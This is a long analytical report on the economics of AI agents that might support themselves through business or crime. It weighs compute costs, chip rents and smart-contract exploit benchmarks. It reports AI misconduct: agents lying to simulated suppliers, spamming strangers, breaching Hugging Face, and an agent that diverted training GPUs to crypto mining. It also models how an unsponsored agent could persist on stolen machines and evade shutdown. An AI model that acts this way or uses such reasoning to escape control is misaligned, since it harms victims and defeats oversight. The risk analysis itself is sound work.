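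The simulated profits also far exceed the cost of running the models. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol's average closing balance was $14,428, with $104 in model fees for the year. Claude Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235 and cost $476 to run. These results are still mediocre, since Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated market. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran competing machines at the same location, each finished with less than it had made alone, and GPT-6 Sol's average fell to $10,530.

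Real vending machines run by AI agents lost money at first. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Project Vend, run with Andon Labs, had a Claude model manage a small office shop for several weeks. IntuitionLabs attributes its early losses to errors including an ill-judged discount scheme. A later machine at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) adds that the newspaper's reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock. The Anthropic machine later became profitable, so better models evidently fixed some of these problems. Attracting customers has been harder. The same Slashdot item describes Andon Labs' San Francisco shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

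The 77-hour trial of fifteen online businesses in December 2026 also suggests that agents will not support themselves soon. Andon Labs' listed losses average $203 per business for Claude Fable 5.2, $256 for Gemini 4 Neon and $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude made eleven of the twelve sales and still lost more than twice as much as Astra, which made none. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. When every business loses money, doing nothing can produce the smallest loss, but it brings in no money to pay for an agent's computing.

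The trial's rules made selling harder. Faisal notes that the agents could not contact strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer easy refunds. An agent without an owner could ignore all three rules. But Bottleneck Labs' seven agents, which did email strangers, also sold nothing in 72 hours.

### Would crime be easier?

One objection is that a criminal agent can skip the parts of business that agents do worst. It needs no satisfied clients or good reviews, and a fraud has to convince its victim only once. It may not need long plans either. In the κ model's base case, an agent has an 80% chance of completing an hour's technical work, at about $22 per success, so accumulated error hardly affects a crime made up of short attempts. The agent can also judge the result more easily, by checking whether the money arrived. The κ model does not address this objection, because it explicitly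 excludes misuse and assumes that agents earn money by selling work to paying customers.

Low reliability would then matter much less. If an attempt costs $17.60 and a success brings in $5,000, the agent breaks even by succeeding once in 284 attempts. An agent doing average freelance projects at $50 each has to succeed about once in 13 attempts to break even.

Some evidence suggests that agents can deceive well enough to gain by it, at least in simulation. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that the price was $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra earned more than either and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so lying was not necessary for the best result. Real suppliers, unlike simulated ones, can also report fraud to the police.

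Bottleneck Labs' trial is the closest thing to a real test. Its agents invoiced strangers for a total of $12,431 and collected nothing. This is weak evidence that such fraud fails, because Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. The trial is better evidence that agents get caught. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News and sent so much spam that one user started a public thread to complain. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8.

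The κ model does not include the risk of being blocked. In the model, a failed attempt wastes some computing and the agent tries again. In practice, a failed crime can also lose the agent its accounts or warn everyone it planned to target next. Suppose the agent that needs one success in 284 attempts to cover its computing costs succeeds at exactly that rate, but each attempt also carries a 1% chance of getting it shut out for good. It would be shut out before its first success about three times in four. To have even odds of earning anything, it would need to succeed about once in 100 attempts, nearly three times the rate that covers its computing costs.

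## The case that human criminals and stolen computing power matter more

An agent that works alone may be unable to continue once it loses its accounts, but a criminal who uses an agent as a tool can open new accounts. Break-even may be the wrong event to forecast, because criminals who use agents could do a great deal of harm before any agent supports itself, and an agent on stolen computers might never need an income.

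### Criminals who use agents as tools

Suppose a crime has ten stages. An agent completes each of the first nine 95% of the time, but the last one, collecting the money, only 10% of the time. Working alone, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If a person who succeeds 90% of the time handles the last stage, the success rate rises to 57%. A weak skill that keeps an agent from supporting itself can therefore matter little to a criminal who uses the agent only for the other stages.

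Criminals started using AI before it could run an attack alone. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. But the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, stated that criminals were already using AI in attacks and that underground markets sold ready-made AI tools. The conclusion about long attacks was out of date by July, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's networks.

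Reports from autumn 2026 describe people and AI agents working together on ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen credentials and let them move through victims' networks. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes an attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an agent, the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Hackers also helped prepare the JadePuffer attack, which an AI then carried out, according to CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026).

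It is harder to tell how common this is. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* could cover anything from a chatbot drafting an email to an agent running the whole intrusion. Investigators may also miss agents without owners, since these could look much like agents with careful owners.

Experts made a similar argument in May 2026 when commenting on a study by Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous AI abilities. The study showed that agents could copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable computers. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the more realistic concern was "threat actors using agentic AI to accelerate familiar attack chains". He thought self-replication was probably less urgent for now than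 ransomware and stolen credentials. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought its rate of improvement was new. Palisade had told the models to replicate, so the test resembled a criminal directing an agent more than an agent escaping.

Watkins argued partly on practical grounds that the largest models need a lot of hardware and that copying one across a company's network would probably create suspicious traffic. OpenAI's agents did not have this problem two months later, because they reached other companies' systems while OpenAI's own hardware kept running the model. A criminal's agent can do the same from a rented server. An agent that has lost its sponsor has to find somewhere else to run the model, so model size is a much bigger handicap for rogue agents than for criminals' tools.

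OpenAI's researchers took that incident as a warning about criminals. At the Black Hat security conference in August, they said that agents taking a cybersecurity test had started leaving notes for one another in a shared file repository. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the notes became a message board where the agents traded discoveries. OpenAI wiped the repository after an outage on July 4, but the agents had a new board within days. They later broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test.

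Michael Dalton, one of the researchers, said that in "the near future" criminals and other attackers would "intentionally deploy, optimize, weaponize, and use offensive agent collectives" of this kind, but he gave no more specific date. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also quoted him as saying that fully automated attacks "are real now". He had much better evidence for this claim than for his forecast about criminals, since OpenAI's agents had already carried out such attacks.

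A criminal could take OpenAI's place by paying for the computing and choosing the goal. That would fit the pattern that Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* found across dozens of AI breaches, in which people set the objective and agents improvised the means.

### Who keeps the money

A criminal who wants to keep the income from a crime has an obvious reason not to give an agent its own wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer who shares a wallet with an agent can restrain it by withdrawing the funds. This makes the arrangement fragile for the agent, but a gang would probably regard it as an advantage, because it could shut down an agent that attracted too much attention.

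However, staying in charge takes time. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* describes hackers who have launched so many attacks with AI that they are too busy to collect the ransoms. If that is common, gangs have a strong incentive to automate collection too. They could still have victims pay into a wallet that only the gang can open, so the gang could keep all the proceeds even if an agent carried out the whole crime.

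A criminal who feared arrest could cut contact with the agent, but would also lose the income. The first agents to keep all their earnings may therefore come from people who release them as experiments or to cause damage, rather than from organised crime.

### Running without a bill

An agent on hijacked computers uses hardware and electricity that their owners pay for, so its inference and server costs are close to zero. When an attempt fails, the agent loses time instead of money. If it also needs no paid tools, it can keep running with no revenue. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, reports a contained experiment at the University of Toronto in which malware using a language model drew its computing power from machines it had infected.

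An agent like this would not be self-financing, but it could still meet Qu and colleagues' broader requirement of "resource autonomy", the ability to obtain enough resources to run without a fixed human sponsor. Those resources include computing as well as money, so a forecast based only on profit would miss such an agent.

An agent that runs on stolen computing power doesn't pay for it, so its growth depends on how fast it gains and loses machines, not on the price of computing. Suppose owners take back a machine after ten days on average. If each copy takes over one new machine every eight days, the number of copies grows by about 2.5% a day and doubles in about four weeks. If each copy needs twelve days to take over a new machine, the number halves in about six weeks.

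Only some stolen machines would be useful to an agent, though. Most ordinary computers cannot run a large model, so an agent that depends on them would probably have to use a smaller, less capable one. It would also need access to accounts and networks. Dalton said OpenAI's agents were "bounded by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with". Blocking payments would do little to stop an agent on stolen machines, but dividing a network into separate sections and limiting what each account can do would restrict it directly.

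### ROME and the mining incident

The best-known case of an agent taking computing power for its own use appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), which a team affiliated with Alibaba published on December 31, 2025. The paper is about training a fairly small open-source agent model called ROME. A short passage on safety describes an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computations in return for newly issued coins. The incident became widely known in March 2026.

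Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its own records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

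The team also found that an agent had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its assigned tasks did not require them. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions and changing its training. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered requests for comment.

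The paper does not report that the agent obtained any coins, controlled a wallet or bought anything. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a model a high score on practice tasks, but does not explain how mining would have raised the score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* notes that the trigger is unclear and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining.

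ROME may not have been the model responsible. The passage appears in a section on preparing training data and places the events during the collection of example runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says it used several language models to produce such examples. Yet in the same passage the team also attributes the events to reinforcement learning, which suggests a model in training. The difference matters for working out why it happened, though in either case an agent appears to have used computing power for a purpose that nobody had given it.

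The agent in this incident was far from financing itself. Alibaba's team supplied the processors and complained that the mining had increased its costs. Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour to rent and earns 20 cents an hour from mining. An agent that rented the processor would lose $1.80 an hour. If it diverted someone else's processor instead, it would gain 20 cents an hour, but only because the owner was still paying the $2. Even if Alibaba's agent did obtain some coins, nothing in the paper suggests that it could have spent them to keep itself running.

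The case also only partly supports the stolen-computing argument. The agent misused machines the team was already running it on, and there is no report that it took over new ones or moved itself to them. The firewall flagged the traffic, and the team could cut off the agent's access. But the case does suggest that an agent may start diverting computing power without a criminal telling it to.

### What an income would still change

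A sponsor can go to prison, run out of money or lose interest. If the agent had its own income, an arrest would punish the person responsible without ending the crimes. This is the best reason to keep forecasting when AI crime could pay for itself, but how much the income matters depends on how quickly defenders can find the agent.

Suppose sponsors last three years on average, and defenders take two months on average to shut an agent down for good. An agent that depends on its sponsor would last about 58 days, and one with a reliable income would last about 61. If defenders needed ten years on average, the figures would be about 2.3 years and ten years. Independence therefore adds about three days when shutdowns are fast and almost eight years when they are slow. The calculation also leaves out a sponsor's ability to restart the agent after a shutdown. As long as shutdowns are fast, a criminal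 with a backup copy may be more persistent than an agent with a reliable income.

Stolen machines have a similar weakness. If an agent has 20 of them and the owners reclaim 5% of those remaining each day, it will have about one left after two months unless it finds replacements. It could lose them much faster if it got into most of them through the same flaw, because the owners might all fix that flaw in the same week. An agent with an income could rent servers while it looked for other machines. Hosting companies could close its accounts if they found them, but a security update to someone else's computers would not affect the rented servers.

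An agent with money also has something the authorities can take. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could attach obligations to an agent's assets and freeze or seize its funds. They also note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, so the authorities would probably have to act where the agent spends its money, such as at an exchange or a hosting company. An agent that runs entirely on stolen machines would have no assets to freeze and no supplier for the authorities to warn.

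Stolen computing could also help an agent become self-financing, because the agent would not need a starting reserve. As long as it kept its machines, it could fail for weeks and then start paying for servers once it found work that covered the cost.

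## What agents cost to run and how fast that cost is falling

The cost of running AI can mean three things: the price of a fixed level of ability, the price of the best model on sale, or the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts. Separating them resolves most of the apparent contradiction between published figures, some of which show AI getting 13 times cheaper every year while others show companies spending more on it than ever.

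Suppose that last year only the best model could do a routine job. That model cost $10 per attempt and succeeded 80% of the time. This year a small model does the job equally well for 77 cents. The new best model costs twice as much as the old one for the same amount of work. People use it for jobs five times as long, and it finishes 40% of them.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the routine job, with the cheapest model that can do it | $10 | $0.77 |
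| The same amount of work, with the best model | $10 | $20 |
| One finished job of the kind people give the best model, failures included | $12.50 | $250 |

An agent's costs could follow any of these rows. If one modest skill keeps earning money, the agent can pay less each year for a model that has it. If defenders fix the easy flaws and rivals take the easy jobs, the agent has to keep buying better models for harder work, and its costs may not fall at all.

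### A fixed level of ability

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes this as a roughly 725-fold decline.

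Other estimates are lower. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) put the fall "very roughly" at five to ten times a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a fall of about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, after adjusting for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 list prices and found a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%).

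| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | What $100 of work would cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% | $8 |
| Epoch AI, February | Cost of reaching a level of capability | 80–90% | $10–20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter | 70% | $30 |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token | 40% | $60 |

Much of this large gap comes from differences in what the estimates measure. Zhu's index covers the price of a token across the whole market, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. That saving can be large. Epoch AI's February article describes two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The April 2025 model used about 43 million output tokens, and the December model used about five million. The cost fell only threefold, so each token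 must have cost nearly three times as much.

An agent choosing its own model would look for the cheapest one that can do the job, which is closer to what Roodman measured. But none of Roodman's five benchmarks is a paid job. Epoch AI warned in a February article that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. Brittleness matters more to an agent working through hundreds of steps than to a model answering exam questions, so the 13-fold figure is probably too optimistic for agent work.

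These savings come from new models. Zhang and colleagues found that prices for models already on sale do not fall, and that developers of closed models changed a model's list price in only 4.8% of months. In Zhu's index, half of the decline came in two months of 2025 when several new models were released, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. An agent's costs would therefore tend to drop suddenly when it switched to a new model, and an agent that never switched would save almost nothing.

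A buyer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter among the services that accept cryptocurrency. An agent would eventually have to switch, because developers typically stop serving a model after about 16 months. If someone had launched the agent and abandoned it, it would have to choose and test a replacement without human help, and the new model might refuse work that the old one accepted.

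### The best model on sale

List prices for top models have moved in different directions. Tunguz (2026), an investor who tracks them, wrote in May that Google's had been tripling each year, that the price of OpenAI's flagship had fallen and then risen, and that Anthropic's prices had held steady or, for its most powerful models, fallen. Across all the models in Zhu's index, the average list price rose by about 7% a year.

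The cost of running the best model depends on both the token price and the number of tokens used per task, and newer models use more tokens per task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord criticizes people for extrapolating the length of tasks agents can do without asking what the work costs. Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, and users pay for the extra length every time they run the model.

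Epoch AI's February article accepts much of this but disputes that costs will stay high. If copying a complicated piece of software cost $50,000 with the first agent able to do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Both positions can be right, because a new ability may be too expensive to pay for itself when it first appears and become affordable a year or two later. A test showing that an agent can commit a crime that brings in money therefore doesn't establish when the proceeds would cover the cost of running the agent.

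### A finished task

An agent rereads its history at every step, so its cost grows faster than the length of its task. *CAPEX* (2026), a robotics paper that used GPT-6 Astra, lists OpenAI's prices per million tokens: $10 for new input, $1 for input the model has recently processed, $12.50 for storing input so that it can be reread at the $1 rate, and $50 for output. Suppose each step of a job adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200. A 100-step job would cost about $7, or about $51 without the $1 rate. A 200-step job would cost about $24, more than three times as much as the 100-step job. An agent can shorten its history by summarising it, but it may then lose something it needs later.

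Failures come on top. An agent that pays $7 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time pays $28 per finished job.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the newest large set of results on long tasks. It gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, including repairing scientific software and reconstructing how an unseen program behaves. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 37 tasks (48.1%), while Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 solved 15.

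Astra therefore attempted about two tasks for each one it solved, and hy4 about five. hy4 would cost less per solved task only if each attempt cost less than about 40% as much as an attempt with Astra. Even then, hy4 might be the worse choice, because the tasks that only a stronger model can solve may pay more. Every model also ran at a very high reasoning setting, which an agent might lower to save money.

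A better rule for giving up would make failed attempts cheaper. Astra made 34 of its 36 timed solutions in the first hour, so stopping every run at that point would have lost two solutions and saved up to two hours on each failure. A one-hour limit would lose most of hy4's solutions, because hy4 typically needed about two hours to solve a task. An agent would have to learn from experience when its own model had stopped making progress, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that models are bad at recognising hopeless work.

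An agent that stops one step short of completing a theft also costs money to run but earns nothing, whereas a customer might pay for a partly finished job. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, models averaged 65% of the marks when graders gave credit for intermediate steps and 22% when only a complete solution counted.

It is unclear whether the cost of a finished task has been falling overall. Zhu tried to measure it and could not establish a decline. But Zhu applied token counts from a single date to every earlier month and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score, so the result doesn't contradict Roodman's finding.

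### Tokens per successful exploit

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, counted the tokens that four generations of Claude models needed for each successful exploit on SCONE-bench. The task is close to a crime, but the agents attack copies of smart contracts, so nobody loses real money.

The number fell steeply, though their post gives two different totals. The main text reports a 70.2% fall in the median across the four generations. The caption to their chart reports a 65.8% fall between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in just under six months. Both the caption and the text describe an average fall of 22% per generation, or about every two months. At that steady rate, the number of tokens would halve in

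2 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.78) ≈ 5.6 months.

The 22% figure does not fit either total well. Four generations have three steps between them, and three falls of 22% produce a total fall of 53%. Three falls averaging 22% could total 66% only if nearly the whole drop came in one generation, unless Xiao and colleagues calculated the average differently. The totals imply shorter halving times of about 3.9 months for the 65.8% figure and 3.4 months for the 70.2% figure.

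These differences look small over six months but grow large over a two-year forecast. A fall of 22% every two months would cut the tokens needed for an exploit by a factor of about 20, while the pace implied by the 70.2% figure would cut them by a factor of about 127. One unusually efficient model could account for most of the trend, and four models from one developer are too few to rule that out. There is also a limit to how far token use can fall, because an agent has to read at least some of a contract before it can attack it.

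Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. Xiao and colleagues estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four, and the price per token can change with a new model. The series covers only successful exploits. When the team ran agents on contracts with no known flaws, most of the cost came from runs that found nothing. Making successful runs cheaper would not reduce that cost unless the failed runs also became shorter.

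### Chip rents

An agent that runs its own copy of a model has to rent specialised chips, and rents have been rising. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, an older but still widely used AI chip, rose from $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as newer chips arrived.

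Later figures show no return to the earlier decline. IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists on October 10, 2026 and found that several had raised their H100 prices. Short-term rents can change much faster. Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* showed this for Nvidia's newer B200 in spring 2026.

| Chip and type of rental | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
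|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |
| H100, Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% |
| H100, Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% |
| B200, spot market | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | +114% |

SemiAnalysis attributes the chip shortage to demand for image and video generation, for open-weight models and above all for groups of agents working through long jobs. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed building. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand has absorbed the increase. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, and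 in November Epoch AI still said demand for chips exceeded supply.

Demand has therefore reversed the fall in chip rents, but it has probably only slowed the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. A 38% rise in five months is small compared with Roodman's trend, which would cut costs by almost two-thirds over the same period. The pause in Zhu's index in the first half of 2026 overlapped with the shortage, but it could also reflect a lack of new models that were both cheap and good, since such models drove the earlier falls.

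For an agent without a sponsor, finding chips could be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis reports that large providers prefer privately negotiated contracts of at least a year, and that the shortage lets them demand more money in advance. An agent with a wallet but no legal identity would have trouble signing such a contract. It would have to use the on-demand market, which mostly offers leftover capacity and had sold out by March 2026. An agent that meets the break-even condition might therefore still be unable to rent chips.

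### Open-weight models and the dollar an hour

An agent that buys tokens from a developer doesn't need to find chips, but the developer can close its account. If the agent uses an open-weight model, it can try another host when it loses one, because many companies can host the same files. The files also remain usable after the developer stops offering the model.

Qu and colleagues' example of cheap operation is MiniMax M2.5, which they say its developer reports can run for about one dollar an hour. That figure applies only "under certain configurations", which they do not specify. They contrast it with agent frameworks such as OpenClaw, which they call extremely token-intensive. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial used about $5.50 of inference an hour while mostly idle, so one dollar is better read as a favourable case than a typical one. Because the price is hourly, slow or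 failed work also raises the cost of each finished job.

A dollar is less than the current hourly rent of a single H100. Companies that sell access to models can charge so little because many customers share their chips. An agent that rented eight H100s for itself at $3.99 an hour each would pay about $766 a day and leave them unused for much of that time. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model, and the model was idle for the rest. If 50 agents could share the same eight chips, each would pay about $15 a day. A lone agent may therefore be unable to afford to run its own model, while agents in a large population could share one quite cheaply. Smaller models need less hardware. *CAPEX* ran Qwen3.8-27B on a single A40, an older and less powerful chip.

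How much ability an agent would lose by using an open model depends on the work. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill most relevant to theft, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open model. On Li and colleagues' long tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 22.1%, while Astra solved 48.1%. A lag of a few months can therefore mean losing a large share of the jobs an agent might earn money from.

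Costs would keep falling while open models caught up. At Roodman's rate, a fixed level of ability becomes about 2.4 times cheaper in four months and 4.5 times cheaper in seven. If a closed model could just break even at some crime today, an open model that matched it half a year later might make a profit, provided that the targets were still there and the price of open models had fallen too. The lag in cyber ability would then delay the first self-financing agents on open models by months.

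An agent that expects its account to be shut down has a reason to pay more for an open model, because once a developer has released a model's files, it cannot withdraw other people's copies. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 released theirs within two weeks of launching the models. Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Those falling prices are a good reason for an ordinary business to stay with a closed model, but they don't protect an agent from losing its account.

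## Whether finding and exploiting software flaws pays

Robbing a smart contract suits an agent without a sponsor better than most other crimes do. It needs no customers, and the proceeds arrive as cryptocurrency, which some sellers of computing accept. Researchers can also measure the proceeds by letting an agent rob a private copy of a contract. Xiao and colleagues note that pricing a flaw in ordinary software takes guesswork about the software's users and the cost of repairs, whereas a flaw in a smart contract is worth about as much as a thief can take out.

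In tests on copies of blockchains, AI agents have taken simulated funds worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a separate test where Xiao and colleagues subtracted the cost of searching for flaws, the profit was $218.

### Robbing copies of real contracts

Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench with Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and published it in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets a copy of the blockchain, up to an hour, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency. It succeeds if it makes a profit of at least 0.1 units. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together they exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated revenue.

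The models' training data could have included accounts of many of these thefts. Of the 34 contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, for at most $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best: it exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after June 1, 2025, and took $3.7 million.

Two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, or $22,000 each on average. One contract, FPC, supplied about $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million. GPT-5 also exploited FPC but took only $1.12 million from it, so two models with the same success rate can take very different amounts. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depended on how much money the contract held at the time and had almost no relation to the complexity of the contract's code.

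None of these totals is a profit, because the testers already knew that every contract in the benchmark had a flaw. A real thief has to search for flawed contracts, and most of those he pays to examine will yield nothing. If each attempt on the 34 newer contracts had cost $1.22, GPT-5's cost per attempt in a later test, three models each making eight attempts per contract would have spent about $1,000 to take $4.6 million, or about $4,600 for every dollar spent. In the later test, where GPT-5 had to do the searching, it took $1.06 for every dollar spent.

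### A profit of $218

In that October 2025 test, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model had one attempt per contract. Both found two zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them), and their exploits took $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5 was the cheaper model to run, at $3,476. That works out to $1,738 for each flaw found, and each exploit took an average of $1,847, for a net gain of $109 per flaw.

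Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous exploitation "can happen today". The test is good evidence that an agent can find new flaws by itself, but weak evidence that it can cover its costs by exploiting them. The $3,476 paid only for the model. It covers the inference and failed attempts in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, but not the servers, other tools and transaction fees. It also leaves out the work of the people who built and ran the system. Another $218 of costs, less than eight cents per contract, would have erased the gain.

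This thin margin could just as easily have been wider. If GPT-5 had cost 30% less to run, the gain would have been about $1,260. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 in October, but Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

| Version of the test | Cost | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Xiao and colleagues reported it | $3,476 | $3,694 | +$218 |
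| With $218 of further costs | $3,694 | $3,694 | $0 |
| With GPT-5 30% cheaper | $2,433 | $3,694 | +$1,261 |
| With the smaller flaw lost to a rival | $3,476 | about $2,500 | about −$980 |
| With the larger flaw at its June value | $3,476 | about $20,000 | about +$16,700 |

Two finds are also too few to establish an average. They are compatible with a long-run rate of 0.24 to 7.2 flaws per sweep of this size, or $450 to $13,300 in revenue at $1,847 per flaw. Even if the true rate is two, an agent that repeated the sweep on equally promising contracts would find one flaw or none about 41% of the time, and would then probably lose money. It would also have to wait for new contracts. These 2,849 took six months to accumulate, so a profit of $218 per sweep works out to $1.20 a day.

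The researchers stole nothing and tried to warn the owners of both contracts. The developers of the first never replied. While the team was working on a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to cryptocurrency hacks, an anonymous outsider recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The team found no way to contact the developer of the second contract, and four days after the agent's discovery a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. To steal the money from both contracts, an agent would have had to act before the outsider and the attacker did.

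### Doubling times

Xiao and colleagues also report that simulated revenue from the newer contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Much of this growth came from the two largest contracts. Without them, revenue reaches about $370,000 by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about 1.9 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies revenue by about 600 and the second by about 80. The share of contracts that agents could exploit grew more slowly still, from 2% to 56%, and it cannot double again because it is already above half.

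In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a second set of results, from tests of Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that thieves had exploited since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release partly because of its skill at writing exploits, took $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. The paper estimates the doubling time at 1.1 months for the models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for the models since.

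This is strong evidence that models are getting better at the task. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. But as a measure of income, the 0.7-month figure has the same weakness as the earlier trend, because 12 contracts are very few and some hold far more money than others. Only Mythos Preview could exploit the makina contract, and only Opus 4.7 could match it on the truebit contract. If a model takes a total of $100,000 from eleven contracts and its successor also exploits a twelfth holding $3.1 million, that one extra success doubles revenue five times.

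The trend also cannot last. Doubling every 0.7 months would multiply revenue by about 145,000 in a year, turning $35 million into $5 trillion. The news site CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) valued all the world's cryptocurrencies at $2.08 trillion on December 1. The limit is much closer for these 12 contracts, because a model that already exploits all of them can raise its score only by taking more from each.

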